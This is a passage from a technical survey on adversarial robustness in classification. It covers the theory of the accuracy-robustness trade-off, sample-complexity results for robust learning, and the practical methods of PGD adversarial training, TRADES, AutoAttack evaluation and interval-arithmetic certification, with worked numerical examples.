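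Nor can a cleverer combination of the features avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under such an attack is at most

pδ / (1 − p)

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%.

After the shift, an input with label +1 and a correct reliable feature looks exactly like a clean input with label −1 and a wrong reliable feature, so the classifier must give both the same label. Inputs with a wrong reliable feature make up 5% of clean inputs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four fifths of them right. It can then be right on at most one fifth of the shifted inputs whose reliable feature is correct. Those inputs are 95% of the total, so the ones it gets right make up at most 19% of all inputs.

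A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. It gives up almost five points of clean accuracy, but under attack it is at least 76 points more accurate than any classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

The proof requires that the reliable feature be imperfect, that the remaining accuracy come from features the adversary can reverse, and that the radius be at least 2m. If p were 1, the reliable feature alone would give perfect accuracy both with and without corruption.

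Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels only weakly related to the label, while robust training gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they supplied only the strongly related pixels. Adding weaker ones raised clean accuracy and reduced robustness.

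### Classes of unequal size

Two overlapping classes can also produce a conflict when one is more common than the other. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same spread. With one feature and a standard deviation of 1, the Bayes classifier returns + above the threshold

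ln((1 − π)/π) / (2μ)

where π is the share of inputs with label +. The classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk has the same form, with μ − ε in place of μ. It is the Bayes classifier for two classes that have each moved ε towards the other.

If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and both thresholds are at 0, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one at every radius below μ. Otherwise, the robust threshold moves further towards the rarer class. With μ = 1, a radius of 0.5 and 20% of inputs in class +, one of the cases that Dobriban and colleagues plot, the figures are:

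| Classifier | Clean error | Corrupted-instance risk | Share of clean + inputs labelled + |
|---|---|---|---|
| + above 0.69 (Bayes classifier) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 62% |
| + above 1.39 (lowest risk) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 35% |
| always − | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Under corruption, the Bayes classifier does worse than one that ignores its input. The classifier with the lowest risk under corruption does better than both, but it misclassifies almost two thirds of the rarer class even on clean inputs.

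With several features, the result for equally common classes holds for Euclidean balls but not always for boxes. In the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, a box of radius 0.2 makes the weak features useless. The Bayes classifier relies on them, so its corrupted-instance risk is about 10%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean error of 2.3% and a corrupted-instance risk of 3.6%. If all the informative features are equally strong, the most accurate classifier also has the lowest corrupted-instance risk. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that for such classes in a box, no classifier has a lower risk than the best linear one, whether or not the classes are equally common.

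With three classes, a robust classifier may never return one of them. Dobriban and colleagues place three normal classes along a line, with 35% of inputs in each outer class and 30% in the middle one. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval to the middle class, but they give a case where a classifier that never returns the middle label has a lower risk under corruption. They observe that, in general, each label's region should either be empty or contain a ball of radius ε. If the region is smaller, corruption can move any input out of it and can move nearby inputs into it. As a result, a slight change in the class shares can make a wide region suddenly disappear, as the region in the opening example does when the radius passes 0.01.

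### Well-separated classes

These conflicts cannot arise if the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart. A classifier that returns the label of the nearest class then has zero corrupted-instance risk at any radius below r, because a corrupted input is less than r from its original, and so from its own class, but more than r from every other class.

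The margin condition of Suggala and colleagues extends this to uncertain labels. A conflict in the distribution therefore requires the Bayes classifier to give different labels to two inputs within 2ε of each other. Such a pair doesn't guarantee a conflict, as the two equally common normal classes show.

To find out whether real images meet the condition, Yang and colleagues measured the largest pixel difference between each image and its nearest neighbour of another class. The table gives the smallest such distances, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1:

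| Images | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Twice the usual radius (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, though only modestly for house numbers. Yang and colleagues exclude a few bad images, including duplicates with conflicting labels. They conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

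Siedel, Vock and colleagues, in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, use the same distances to choose how much random noise to test with. The CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 allows a radius of 27/255. In a dataset of 4,674 points with two features, the smallest distance was 0.008. They expected larger distances for images, because the box distance between two images is the largest difference across 3,072 features. They found that training with a little uniform noise slightly improved clean accuracy, which they take as evidence against an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness to random corruption. This finding doesn't carry over to worst-case corruption.

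The separation argument has a serious problem when inputs have many features. Two images count as far apart if a single pixel differs by enough, and with thousands of pixels, one nearly always does. The example by Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 60,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features, noise alone would almost certainly put all pairs with opposite labels more than 4 apart. That is over 60 times the radius of 0.06 at which the conflict provably exists.

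Yang and colleagues reply that the distribution in that example is not r-separated, because normal distributions are unbounded, whereas real images are r-separated. But they measured only samples, and with this many features, a sample isn't enough to determine which kind of distribution it came from. They acknowledge that the distances don't imply a perfect classifier for the whole distribution. The distances do show that some classifier is accurate and robust on these particular images, but finding it may require already knowing the test labels.

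### Data with few underlying dimensions

The features of real data are rarely as independent as the 10,000 weak ones. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, consider features that depend on far fewer hidden quantities. For two families of distributions, they prove that a classifier can then be nearly optimal in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. They also ran experiments on a model of this kind fitted to handwritten digits.

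Structure among the features can help. In an extreme case, suppose 1,000 features are exact copies of one measurement, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean 2 for one label and −2 for the other. The two labels are equally common. A classifier that returns the sign of the average has the lowest clean error. The adversary has no independent weak features to reverse, and a perturbation within a box of radius ε moves the average by at most ε, just as it would move a single measurement, so this classifier also has the lowest corrupted-instance risk.

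This distribution doesn't force a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but a developer who measures only clean accuracy still has no reason to prefer this robust classifier. Another classifier could add a thousand times the difference between the first two copies to the average. That difference is zero on clean inputs, so the clean error is the same. Under corruption, the adversary could make the difference 2ε, and the added term would then dominate the score.

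### How far does the boundary move?

Even where the two optima differ, they may be close together. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the inputs that the Bayes classifier and the most robust classifier assign to one of two labels. Within any bounded part of the input space, the boundaries of these regions are at most

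- a constant times √ε apart if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- a constant times ε apart if the boundary is smooth enough

The theorem covers boxes as well as Euclidean balls. For boxes, some shapes with corners count as smooth, including a box itself.

It requires that the density of each class vary continuously, and that the difference between the two densities grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The opening example breaks this condition because its label changes abruptly. The two normal classes of unequal size satisfy it. For those classes, reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.1 puts the robust threshold at 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the Bayes classifier, and the clean error rises by less than 0.05 percentage points. The increase is so small because the two labels are almost equally likely near the boundary, so choosing the less likely one adds little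 error. Whenever this condition holds, shifting the boundary by order ε raises the clean error only by order ε².

This is compatible with the larger losses that Zhang, Peng and Yang found, because they choose the distribution and the radius in the opposite order. Morris and colleagues fix a distribution and then shrink the radius, so eventually every region is wide compared with the radius. Zhang, Peng and Yang fix the radius and then look for the worst distribution, which can have regions just narrow enough to produce those losses.

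The constant limits the theorem's usefulness for images. In the smooth case, it typically grows in proportion to the number of features. With 3,072 features and a radius of 8/255, their product is about 96, while brightness ranges only from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is tiny, the bound is too loose to restrict where the boundary can be.

### Conflicts from limited models and limited data

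Some conflicts between accuracy and robustness come from the limits of the classifier rather than from the distribution, and a more flexible classifier removes them. Suppose there are three possible inputs with two features: (0, 3) and (3, 0) have label − and probability 0.45 each, and (2, 2) has label + and probability 0.1. Inputs with different labels are 2 apart in box distance, so the boxes of radius 0.5 around them are 1 apart. A classifier that returns + only where both features are between 1 and 3 is correct everywhere in all three boxes.

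Linear classifiers can also label the three clean inputs correctly, for example by returning + when the features add up to more than 3.5. But every linear classifier that does so fails under corruption on (2, 2) and at least one other input, so its risk is at least 0.55. The best linear classifier under corruption labels every input −, with a risk of 0.1. A developer who tried only linear classifiers would see a conflict similar to the one in the opening example and might wrongly blame the data.

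Morris and colleagues stress this explanation and cite Nakkiran, who had proposed that robustness is at odds with simplicity rather than with accuracy. They describe the example by Tsipras and colleagues as a conflict between robustness and accuracy among linear classifiers. However, the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so a more flexible classifier can't avoid the conflict in that example.

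A limited sample can also create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes that a straight line can separate with just enough room for the boxes. Any line between the classes is perfectly accurate, but only one is perfectly robust. To find it, the learner needs examples close to the edges of both classes. Without them, training can produce an accurate classifier that isn't robust.

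Training for robustness on a small sample can also reduce clean accuracy, even when the two goals would not conflict given unlimited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training, which can also use unlabelled examples, removes this kind of conflict in linear regression without noise.

Much of the difficulty for image networks is in generalising robustness to new images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack, but only 44% of test images. The network could therefore represent a classifier that was robust on most of its training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

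Tsipras and colleagues report evidence against a shortage of data as the only cause of the accuracy loss. With few training examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the sample grew, and with the full datasets adversarial training reduced clean accuracy. A shortage of data alone would more likely produce a loss that shrinks as the sample grows. Still, the full datasets are small for inputs with thousands of features, so the trend may not continue.

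The usual argument that an accurate and robust image classifier must exist is that people are an example of one. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier would have to give up part of the machines' lead in clean accuracy.

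## How much data does it take to learn the target?

Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was far more accurate under attack on its training images than on new ones, so it had fitted its sample without learning the target. Learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs to avoid this.

The usual set-up fixes a class H of candidate classifiers, such as all linear ones. The learner receives n clean, labelled examples and must return a classifier whose corrupted-instance risk is at most α above the lowest such risk in H. It may fail with a small probability δ, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

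### Reweighting, refitting and averaging

For a finite class H, Feige and colleagues gave an algorithm that relies on an ordinary fitting routine. The routine knows nothing about corruption and only finds the classifier in H with the smallest weighted number of errors. Each input has at most m possible corruptions. The algorithm works as follows:

1. List every corrupted copy of every training example, give it the label of the original, and start with a weight of 1.
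2. Rescale the weights so that the copies of each example add up to 1.
3. Run the fitting routine on the weighted copies.
4. Multiply the weight of every copy that the new classifier mislabels by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number.
5. Go back to step 2. After T rounds, average all the classifiers.

Suppose an example has three copies and the first classifier mislabels only the third. With η = 0.5, the third copy's share of the weight rises from 33% to 43%, so the next classifier is more likely to label it correctly. The weights represent an adversary who gradually learns which corruptions do the most damage, and each new classifier is the best reply to the current weights. Over many rounds, the average of these classifiers approaches the learner's best strategy against the adversary. To label an input, the learner picks one of the T classifiers at random.

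Ignoring constant factors, the sample bound is

n ≥ (1/α⁴) log(|H|/δ)

where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class. With a million classifiers, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 168,000 examples, and halving α multiplies it by 16. The stated bound doesn't depend on m, although the proof seems to need a further factor of about log m. It replaces a long average of classifiers by a short one, and the replacement has to be accurate on all m copies of an input at once.

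The theorem also requires 4n ln(m)/α² rounds, or about 155 million for the same sample with ten corruptions per input. The method is efficient in theory because its running time is polynomial, but it is far from practical at this size.

### When fitting the sample fails

Infinite classes need a different measure of size from log |H|. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number v of inputs that its classifiers can label in all 2ᵛ possible ways. Rules of the form "+ above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give a single number either label, but can't label the smaller of two numbers + and the larger −. Linear classifiers on d features have a VC dimension of d + 1.

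For clean error, the number of examples needed in the worst case is of the order of

- (v + log(1/δ)) / α if some classifier in H makes no errors
- (v + log(1/δ)) / α² otherwise

A learner can get close to these figures by choosing a classifier in H with the fewest errors on the sample. The obvious counterpart for corruption is robust fitting, which chooses a classifier in H that fails on the fewest training boxes. Adversarial training approximates robust fitting.

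Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that robust fitting can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. Roughly, their construction uses 30 inputs with label + whose boxes do not overlap. Every classifier in H returns + except at ten "holes", single points where it returns −, each in a different box. There is one classifier for each choice of ten boxes, and no two share a hole. The VC dimension is only 1 because if one classifier has holes at two given points, no other classifier has a hole at either of them.

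Now suppose that the data come only from the 20 boxes where one particular classifier has no holes, so a risk of zero is possible. After ten examples, the learner has seen at most ten of these boxes. It can choose a classifier with no holes in the boxes it has seen, but then all ten holes are in boxes it hasn't seen, and it can't tell which of those the data can come from. On average, at least five holes are in the 20 boxes that the data come from, so the average risk is at least 1/4.

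A larger sample would be enough for this small example. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine infinitely many such classes, with more and more boxes, into one class that still has a VC dimension of 1. For any sample size, there is then a distribution on which no learner succeeds if it has to choose its answer from the class.

The learner can avoid the problem by returning a classifier from outside the class H. In the small example, a majority vote of any three classifiers in H has no holes, since no two of them have a hole in the same place. Learning theorists call a learner proper if its output must belong to H and improper if it need not. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can succeed for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set.

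Their sample bound, however, grew with v × v*, up to logarithmic factors. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in H for which every combination of answers occurs on some input. It can be as high as 2ᵛ⁺¹ − 1, or 2,047 for a VC dimension of 10. For seven years, it remained possible that robustness needs exponentially more data than clean accuracy in the worst case.

### Voting over many fits

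Two 2026 papers showed that the worst-case sample size is the same, up to constants, with and without corruption. In August, Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/α examples are enough if some classifier in H has zero corrupted-instance risk. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same in September, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They also matched the ordinary bound when no classifier in H has zero corrupted-instance risk, a case where Montasser's result has extra logarithmic factors.

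Both methods are forms of bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the sample and takes a vote. Montasser explains that voting helps because different fits are wrong in different places. A single robust fit may be wrong somewhere in a fixed share of the boxes, however large the sample is. But at the worst point of a typical box, only a small share of the fits is wrong, and this share shrinks as the sample grows.

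Hanneke and Shaeiri call their version binomial bagging:

1. Take every subset of the n training examples. This is equivalent to keeping each example with probability 1/2 and considering all outcomes.
2. Run robust fitting on each subset.
3. Label a new input by a majority vote of the 2ⁿ resulting classifiers.

Their proof uses a leave-one-out test. Remove one example, build the vote from the others, and check whether it is right throughout the removed example's box. Repeat this for every example. If some classifier in H has no failures on the sample, the test fails for at most 60v examples, however large n is. The argument runs as follows:

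1. Let q be the number of failures. For each failed example i, pick a point zᵢ in its box that the vote gets wrong.
2. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of the fits on those subsets mislabel zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all fits are wrong at zᵢ.
3. An average fit is therefore wrong at a quarter or more of the q points, which means that at least 1/16 of the fits are wrong at a fifth or more of them.
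4. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most about (eq/v)ᵛ different patterns of errors on q points, where e is about 2.718. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore be common.
5. A fit on a subset that includes example i is right throughout that example's box, so it is right at zᵢ. Every fit with the common pattern must have omitted all the examples it gets wrong. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of the subsets does this.

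Together, these steps give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)ᵛ. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60v.

A future example is statistically the same as one left out of the sample, so the expected risk is at most 60v/n, where v is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. With v = 10 and n = 60,000, this bound is 1%. A further vote, over classifiers built from initial segments of the sample, turns the bound on expected risk into a guarantee that holds with high probability.

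The proof does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation set, because a single point zᵢ represents each failed box. But the guarantee is only relative to the best classifier in H, so if that classifier has a risk of 40%, the learner's risk may be slightly higher.

### Why robustness can still need more data

These theorems seem to contradict an older result. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two equally likely classes with normally distributed features. Suppose each of d features has mean +1 or −1 for one label and the opposite mean for the other, the learner doesn't know which sign belongs to which feature, and the standard deviation σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). One example is then enough for a clean error below 1%, but robustness in a box of fixed radius takes on the order of √d examples, up to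 a logarithmic factor.

The learner can multiply each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and use the average as the weights of a linear classifier. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) sketch why corruption makes this harder. On a clean input, the useful parts of the weights add up to a score of about d, while the errors in the weights mostly cancel. An adversary can change the input so that the errors add up instead. With n examples, the error in each weight is about σ/√n, so when the errors are much larger than the useful parts, the attack lowers the score by about εdσ/√n. Keeping this below d requires n to exceed roughly ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

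With 10,000 features, σ = 5 and a radius of 0.5, the figures for this classifier are approximately:

| Training examples | Average clean score | Largest drop in the box | Clean error | Corrupted-instance risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | under 0.01% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | practically 0 | about 70% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | practically 0 | under 1% |

A better algorithm can't close the gap. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learner has an expected risk of at least nearly 1/2, which is essentially no better than always giving the same label. The adversary in this proof doesn't need to know the classifier, because it applies one fixed change to each class.

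The two results are compatible because the 2026 theorems give a sample size that is enough for every distribution, while the other result concerns a Gaussian, which is much easier than the hardest distribution. For linear classifiers with 10,000 features and α = 1%, the theorems' sample size is on the order of a million examples, with or without corruption. In the table, the Gaussian needs one example for clean accuracy and about ten for robustness. A ratio of one between the worst cases does not determine the ratio for a particular distribution, a distinction Montasser and colleagues had already drawn in 2019.

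For some distributions the ratio is very large. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes inputs with many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary table maps the large features to the label, and the sign of the tiny feature also equals the label. A learner that uses the tiny feature is always right on clean inputs. If an adversary can set that feature to zero, the learner has to know the table. With 26 large features, the table has about 67 million entries, so a million examples leave robust accuracy below 51% on average.

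The VC dimension also explains this. A class that contains a robust classifier for every possible table has a VC dimension of 67 million, so in the worst case it needs a huge number of samples even for clean accuracy. The clean problem needs few samples only because a much smaller class, which contains no robust classifier, fits the data.

For some data, robustness requires no extra examples. In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label only slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough. MNIST's handwritten digits are almost black and white, and adding such a rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. On photographs of house numbers, which lack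 this structure, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as the training set grew.

A developer works with one distribution, so the Gaussian result is the better practical warning that a dataset large enough for clean accuracy may be too small for robustness. The 2026 theorems are more useful for the method they suggest, which is voting. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over adversarially trained networks would improve robustness on new inputs.

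### Learning from examples in a prompt

The √d gap also appears when a model learns in context, picking up a new task from labelled examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Kumano analysed linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models, in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026). After adversarial training on many Gaussian tasks, such a model can approach the lowest reachable risk on a new task using only clean examples.

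The model needs one example to come within a fixed margin of the lowest reachable error on clean inputs, but on the order of √d examples on corrupted ones. Kumano uses Euclidean balls instead of boxes, with a radius that cancels all but a constant amount of the distance between a class mean and the midpoint of the two classes. With n examples, the error in the model's estimate of the right direction reduces this distance by about √d/n. That reduction is negligible on clean inputs, where the full distance is about √d, but under attack it has to be smaller than the constant that remains, so n must be of order √d. Adversarial training on earlier tasks doesn't remove the need for these extra examples.

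### Enough data but too much computation

These sample sizes ignore computing time. Exact binomial bagging needs 2ⁿ robust fits, which is infeasible even for 100 examples. Fitting a random selection of the subsets also works, and the fits can run in parallel, but it takes on the order of v* fits, where v* is the dual VC dimension. Montasser proves that for some classes, a learner that makes fewer than v* calls to a robust fitting routine can fail however many examples it has. With a VC dimension of 10, v* may be 2,047, whereas three ordinary fits and a vote are enough for clean accuracy. The problem is much milder for linear classifiers, because their v* is no larger than about v.

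The methods also assume that each robust fit is exact. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that even computing how often a given neural network is correct throughout the perturbation set is NP-hard in general. Adversarial training relies on an imperfect search, so the theorems do not apply to it directly.

Other problems remain hard whatever the method. Gourdeau and colleagues show how to turn a hard learning problem into one that is easy on clean inputs but hard to learn robustly. A simple example starts with a rule on binary features that no fast algorithm can learn, assuming, as much of cryptography does, that such rules exist. Each input contains three copies of every feature, plus one extra feature that gives the label. On clean inputs, the learner only has to read the extra feature. If an adversary may flip one feature, the extra one becomes useless, but a majority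 vote among each set of three copies still recovers the original features. A robust classifier therefore exists, and a modest sample may contain enough information to identify it, but finding it means learning the hard rule.

### The error-region target

The error-region definition uses the true label of the altered input. Under this definition, almost no class of rules can be learned without assumptions about the distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this for binary features and an adversary who can flip only one of them. The only exceptions are classes with a single rule, or with two rules that disagree on every input.

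In their simplest example, the true label equals either feature 1 or feature 2, but the two features always agree in the data, so a learner cannot tell from any sample which one determines the label. Flipping one feature makes the two possible rules disagree, so any classifier is wrong on the resulting input under one of them. Any classifier the learner returns has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 under at least one of the rules. A classifier that outputs feature 1 still has zero clean error under both.

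Corrupted-instance learning avoids this impossibility because its standard of success is lower. Suppose features 1 and 2 always have the same value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other features are. An input that starts with 0, 0 and one that starts with 1, 1 can then both be corrupted to start with 0, 1, so no classifier has a corrupted-instance risk below 1/2. A constant classifier achieves a risk of 1/2 without any data. Under the error-region definition, the true rule has a risk of zero, and a successful learner would have to get close to zero.

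Overlapping boxes with different labels also keep the risk above zero. Gourdeau and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the perturbation sets around the data join into one connected region, so the risk can be zero only if the true label is the same throughout that region.

The error-region target becomes learnable for some classes under assumptions about the distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues assume that flipping one feature changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor, which rules out two features that always agree. A decision list is a chain of rules such as "if this feature is 1, answer yes; otherwise go on to the next rule." Under Gourdeau and colleagues' assumption, decision lists are learnable from a polynomial number of examples if the adversary may flip on the order of log n features, where n is now the number of features.

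Beyond this logarithmic limit, checklists of required items are too hard to learn even when all inputs are equally likely. Take two checklists of 40 items each, with no items in common. A random input has about a one in a trillion chance of satisfying a given checklist, so a realistic sample contains only the label "no" and the learner can't use it to distinguish the two. But an adversary with 20 flips can complete a given checklist on more than half of all inputs, usually without completing the other. Any classifier the learner returns therefore has an error-region risk of at least about 1/4 for one of the two checklists. A learner that can query the true labels of inputs it chooses avoids this problem because it can identify the checklist exactly.

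## How are models trained and tested for it, and what does it cost in clean accuracy?

Nobody can reliably find the worst point in a box for a neural network of useful size, so developers use bounds on the worst-case loss. A search gives a lower bound by finding a bad point, which may not be the worst. A proof gives an upper bound that no point in the box can exceed, although perhaps no point reaches it. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) describe the main training methods in terms of these bounds. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound, and certified training minimises an upper bound.

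### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training repeats the following steps for each batch of training images:

1. Start from a random point in the box around each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each feature whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every feature by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Clip the result, so that any feature outside the box returns to the nearest edge.
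5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually ten times.
6. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.

The search in steps 1 to 5 is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. In a formula, one move is

x′ ← clip( x′ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x′) )

where α is the step size. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten moves of 2/255 in a box of radius 8/255. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, so its allowed range is 92 to 108. If the search starts at 103 and more brightness keeps raising the loss, the pixel goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which step 4 clips to 108.

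For a linear classifier, a single step of size ε reaches the worst corner of the box. A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so several shorter steps usually reach a higher loss.

The ten-step search makes each round of training take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Single-step methods need much less compute, but they can collapse suddenly, which means the network learns to resist the one-step search but loses almost all its robustness to longer ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its fast method collapsed in half of the runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 network correctly classified 50.45% of CIFAR-10 test images under a strong set of attacks at radius 8/255. The only method with a higher score in that comparison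 used several search steps and took several times as much compute.

Adversarial training also overfits more than ordinary training. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, prove that the gap between training loss and test loss in adversarial training equals the gap for ordinary training plus a positive term. The usual remedy is to attack some held-out images after each pass through the data and keep the version of the network that does best. Bennouna and colleagues instead give more weight to altered images with a high loss. They prove that the resulting training loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the loss under attack on new data. The proof assumes that training finds the exact worst point in each box, but the search may miss it.

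### How TRADES sets the balance

Standard adversarial training uses only the altered images. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues based on their split of corrupted-instance risk into clean error and boundary error, has a term for each part:

TRADES loss = loss on the clean input + β × largest change in the predicted probabilities within the box

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal, measures the change. Like prediction-change risk, this term does not depend on the true label. The developer chooses β, and a larger value gives stability more weight relative to clean accuracy.

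Suppose there are two labels. Network A gives the true label a probability of 90% on the clean input and 60% at the worst point in the box. Network B gives it 80% and 70%.

| | Loss on the clean input | Change within the box | Total with β = 0.5 | Total with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.219 | 1.24 |
| Network B | 0.223 | 0.026 | 0.236 | 0.35 |

With β = 0.5, training favors network A, which is more confident on the clean input. Raising β to 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, makes training favor the steadier network B.

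### Testing by attack

An attack proves that the classifier fails on an input if it finds a point in the box that the classifier mislabels, but the classifier may still fail there if the attack finds none. The share of test inputs on which attacks succeed is therefore a lower bound on the corrupted-instance risk on the test set. Benchmarks usually report the remaining share as "robust accuracy", which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on that set.

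Testing with a weak attack overestimates a model's robustness. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels. Its gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point, even though a change of 8/255 can push many pixels to a different level and cause an error. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can also arise unintentionally. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, cites evidence that TRADES masks gradients at some settings.

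The standard test since 2020 has been AutoAttack, which runs several attacks with fixed settings. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them, they are:

- two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different losses
- an attack that looks for the nearest point with a different label
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and needs no gradient

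Talluri recounts that Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, applied it to more than 50 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. For models without masked gradients, the difference between AutoAttack and a simpler attack can be small. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack gives accuracies only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack. But AutoAttack also misses errors. Talluri describes a later attack that was stronger on 16 of 20 defended models.

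### Certificates and interval arithmetic

If a model labels a test input correctly and a certificate proves that the prediction stays the same throughout the box around it, that input can't fail. The share of test inputs that don't meet both conditions is therefore an upper bound on the corrupted-instance risk for the test set. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the certificate proves only that the prediction is stable. Testers can check that it is also correct because they know the true labels. Once the model is in use, the true label of a new input is usually unknown, and a certified prediction could still be wrong throughout the box.

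The cheapest proof for a neural network is interval arithmetic, which carries a range for each number through the network. Take the input (0.6, 0.5) with true label + and a box of radius 0.1. A layer of two neurons computes

z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

Each neuron then replaces a negative value by zero, an operation called ReLU. Call the results a₁ and a₂. The network returns + if the score a₁ − a₂ is positive. The ranges are:

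1. z₁ is 0.7 at the centre of the box and can change by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so it lies between 0.4 and 1.0.
2. z₂ is 0.1 at the centre and can change by 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3.
3. After ReLU, a₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.0, and a₂ between 0 and 0.3.
4. The score is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 1.0 − 0 = 1.0.

The lowest possible score is positive, so every point in the box gets the label +, and the input has a certificate.

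The true scores in this box run from 0.4 to 0.7. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it combines the lowest a₁ with the highest a₂. These can't occur together, since the lowest a₁ requires a small x₁ and the highest a₂ requires a large x₁. At a radius of 0.15, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −0.15 and the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.25. The method certifies this input only for radii below 0.12, but the network is right for all radii below 0.233. In deeper networks, the excess width can grow from layer to layer.

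Splitting the problem into cases can recover what the intervals lose. At a radius of 0.15, there are two cases for the second neuron:

- If z₂ is negative, a₂ is 0 and the score equals z₁, which is at least 0.25.
- Otherwise the score is (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁, which is at least 0.45.

The score is positive in both cases, so the input has a certificate after all. This method, called branch and bound, can decide every input given enough time. But 30 neurons that may be either positive or negative can require up to about a billion cases. The software can also contain bugs. Talluri cites a study that found them in three established verifiers.

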